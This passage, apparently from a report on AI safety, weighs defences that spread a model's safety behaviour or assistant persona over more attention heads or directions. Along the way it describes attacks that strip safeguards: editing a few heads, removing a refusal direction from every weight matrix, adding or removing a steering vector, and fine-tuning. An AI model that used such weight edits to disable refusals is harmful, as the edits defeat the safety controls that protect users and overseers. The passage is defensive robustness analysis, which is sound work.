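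Another option is to spread the behaviour over more parts of the network. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that current safety training relies too heavily on a small group of heads. It proposes dropping whole heads during training so that the others learn the safety behaviour too, and reports that this makes models more robust without degrading their general abilities. The same training might make a persona less dependent on a few heads, such as the three that Izawa and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B.

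Spreading the persona across more heads would hinder someone who edits only a few. It would do little against an edit that removes a direction from every matrix, which worked on GLM-5.3-Flash even though no single group of parts accounted for its refusals. It would also make some repairs harder, such as the one that restored safe medical advice by copying 17 heads from a clean model. But an attacker who had to change more heads might leave a more obvious difference from the original weights.

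Spreading a persona over many directions would be a bigger change. It could hinder an attacker who adds or removes a single vector, but probably not one who fine-tunes. The developer would also lose some control, because the minimum that Lu and colleagues set on activations along the Assistant Axis would preserve less of the assistant's character if that character no longer lay mainly along one direction.
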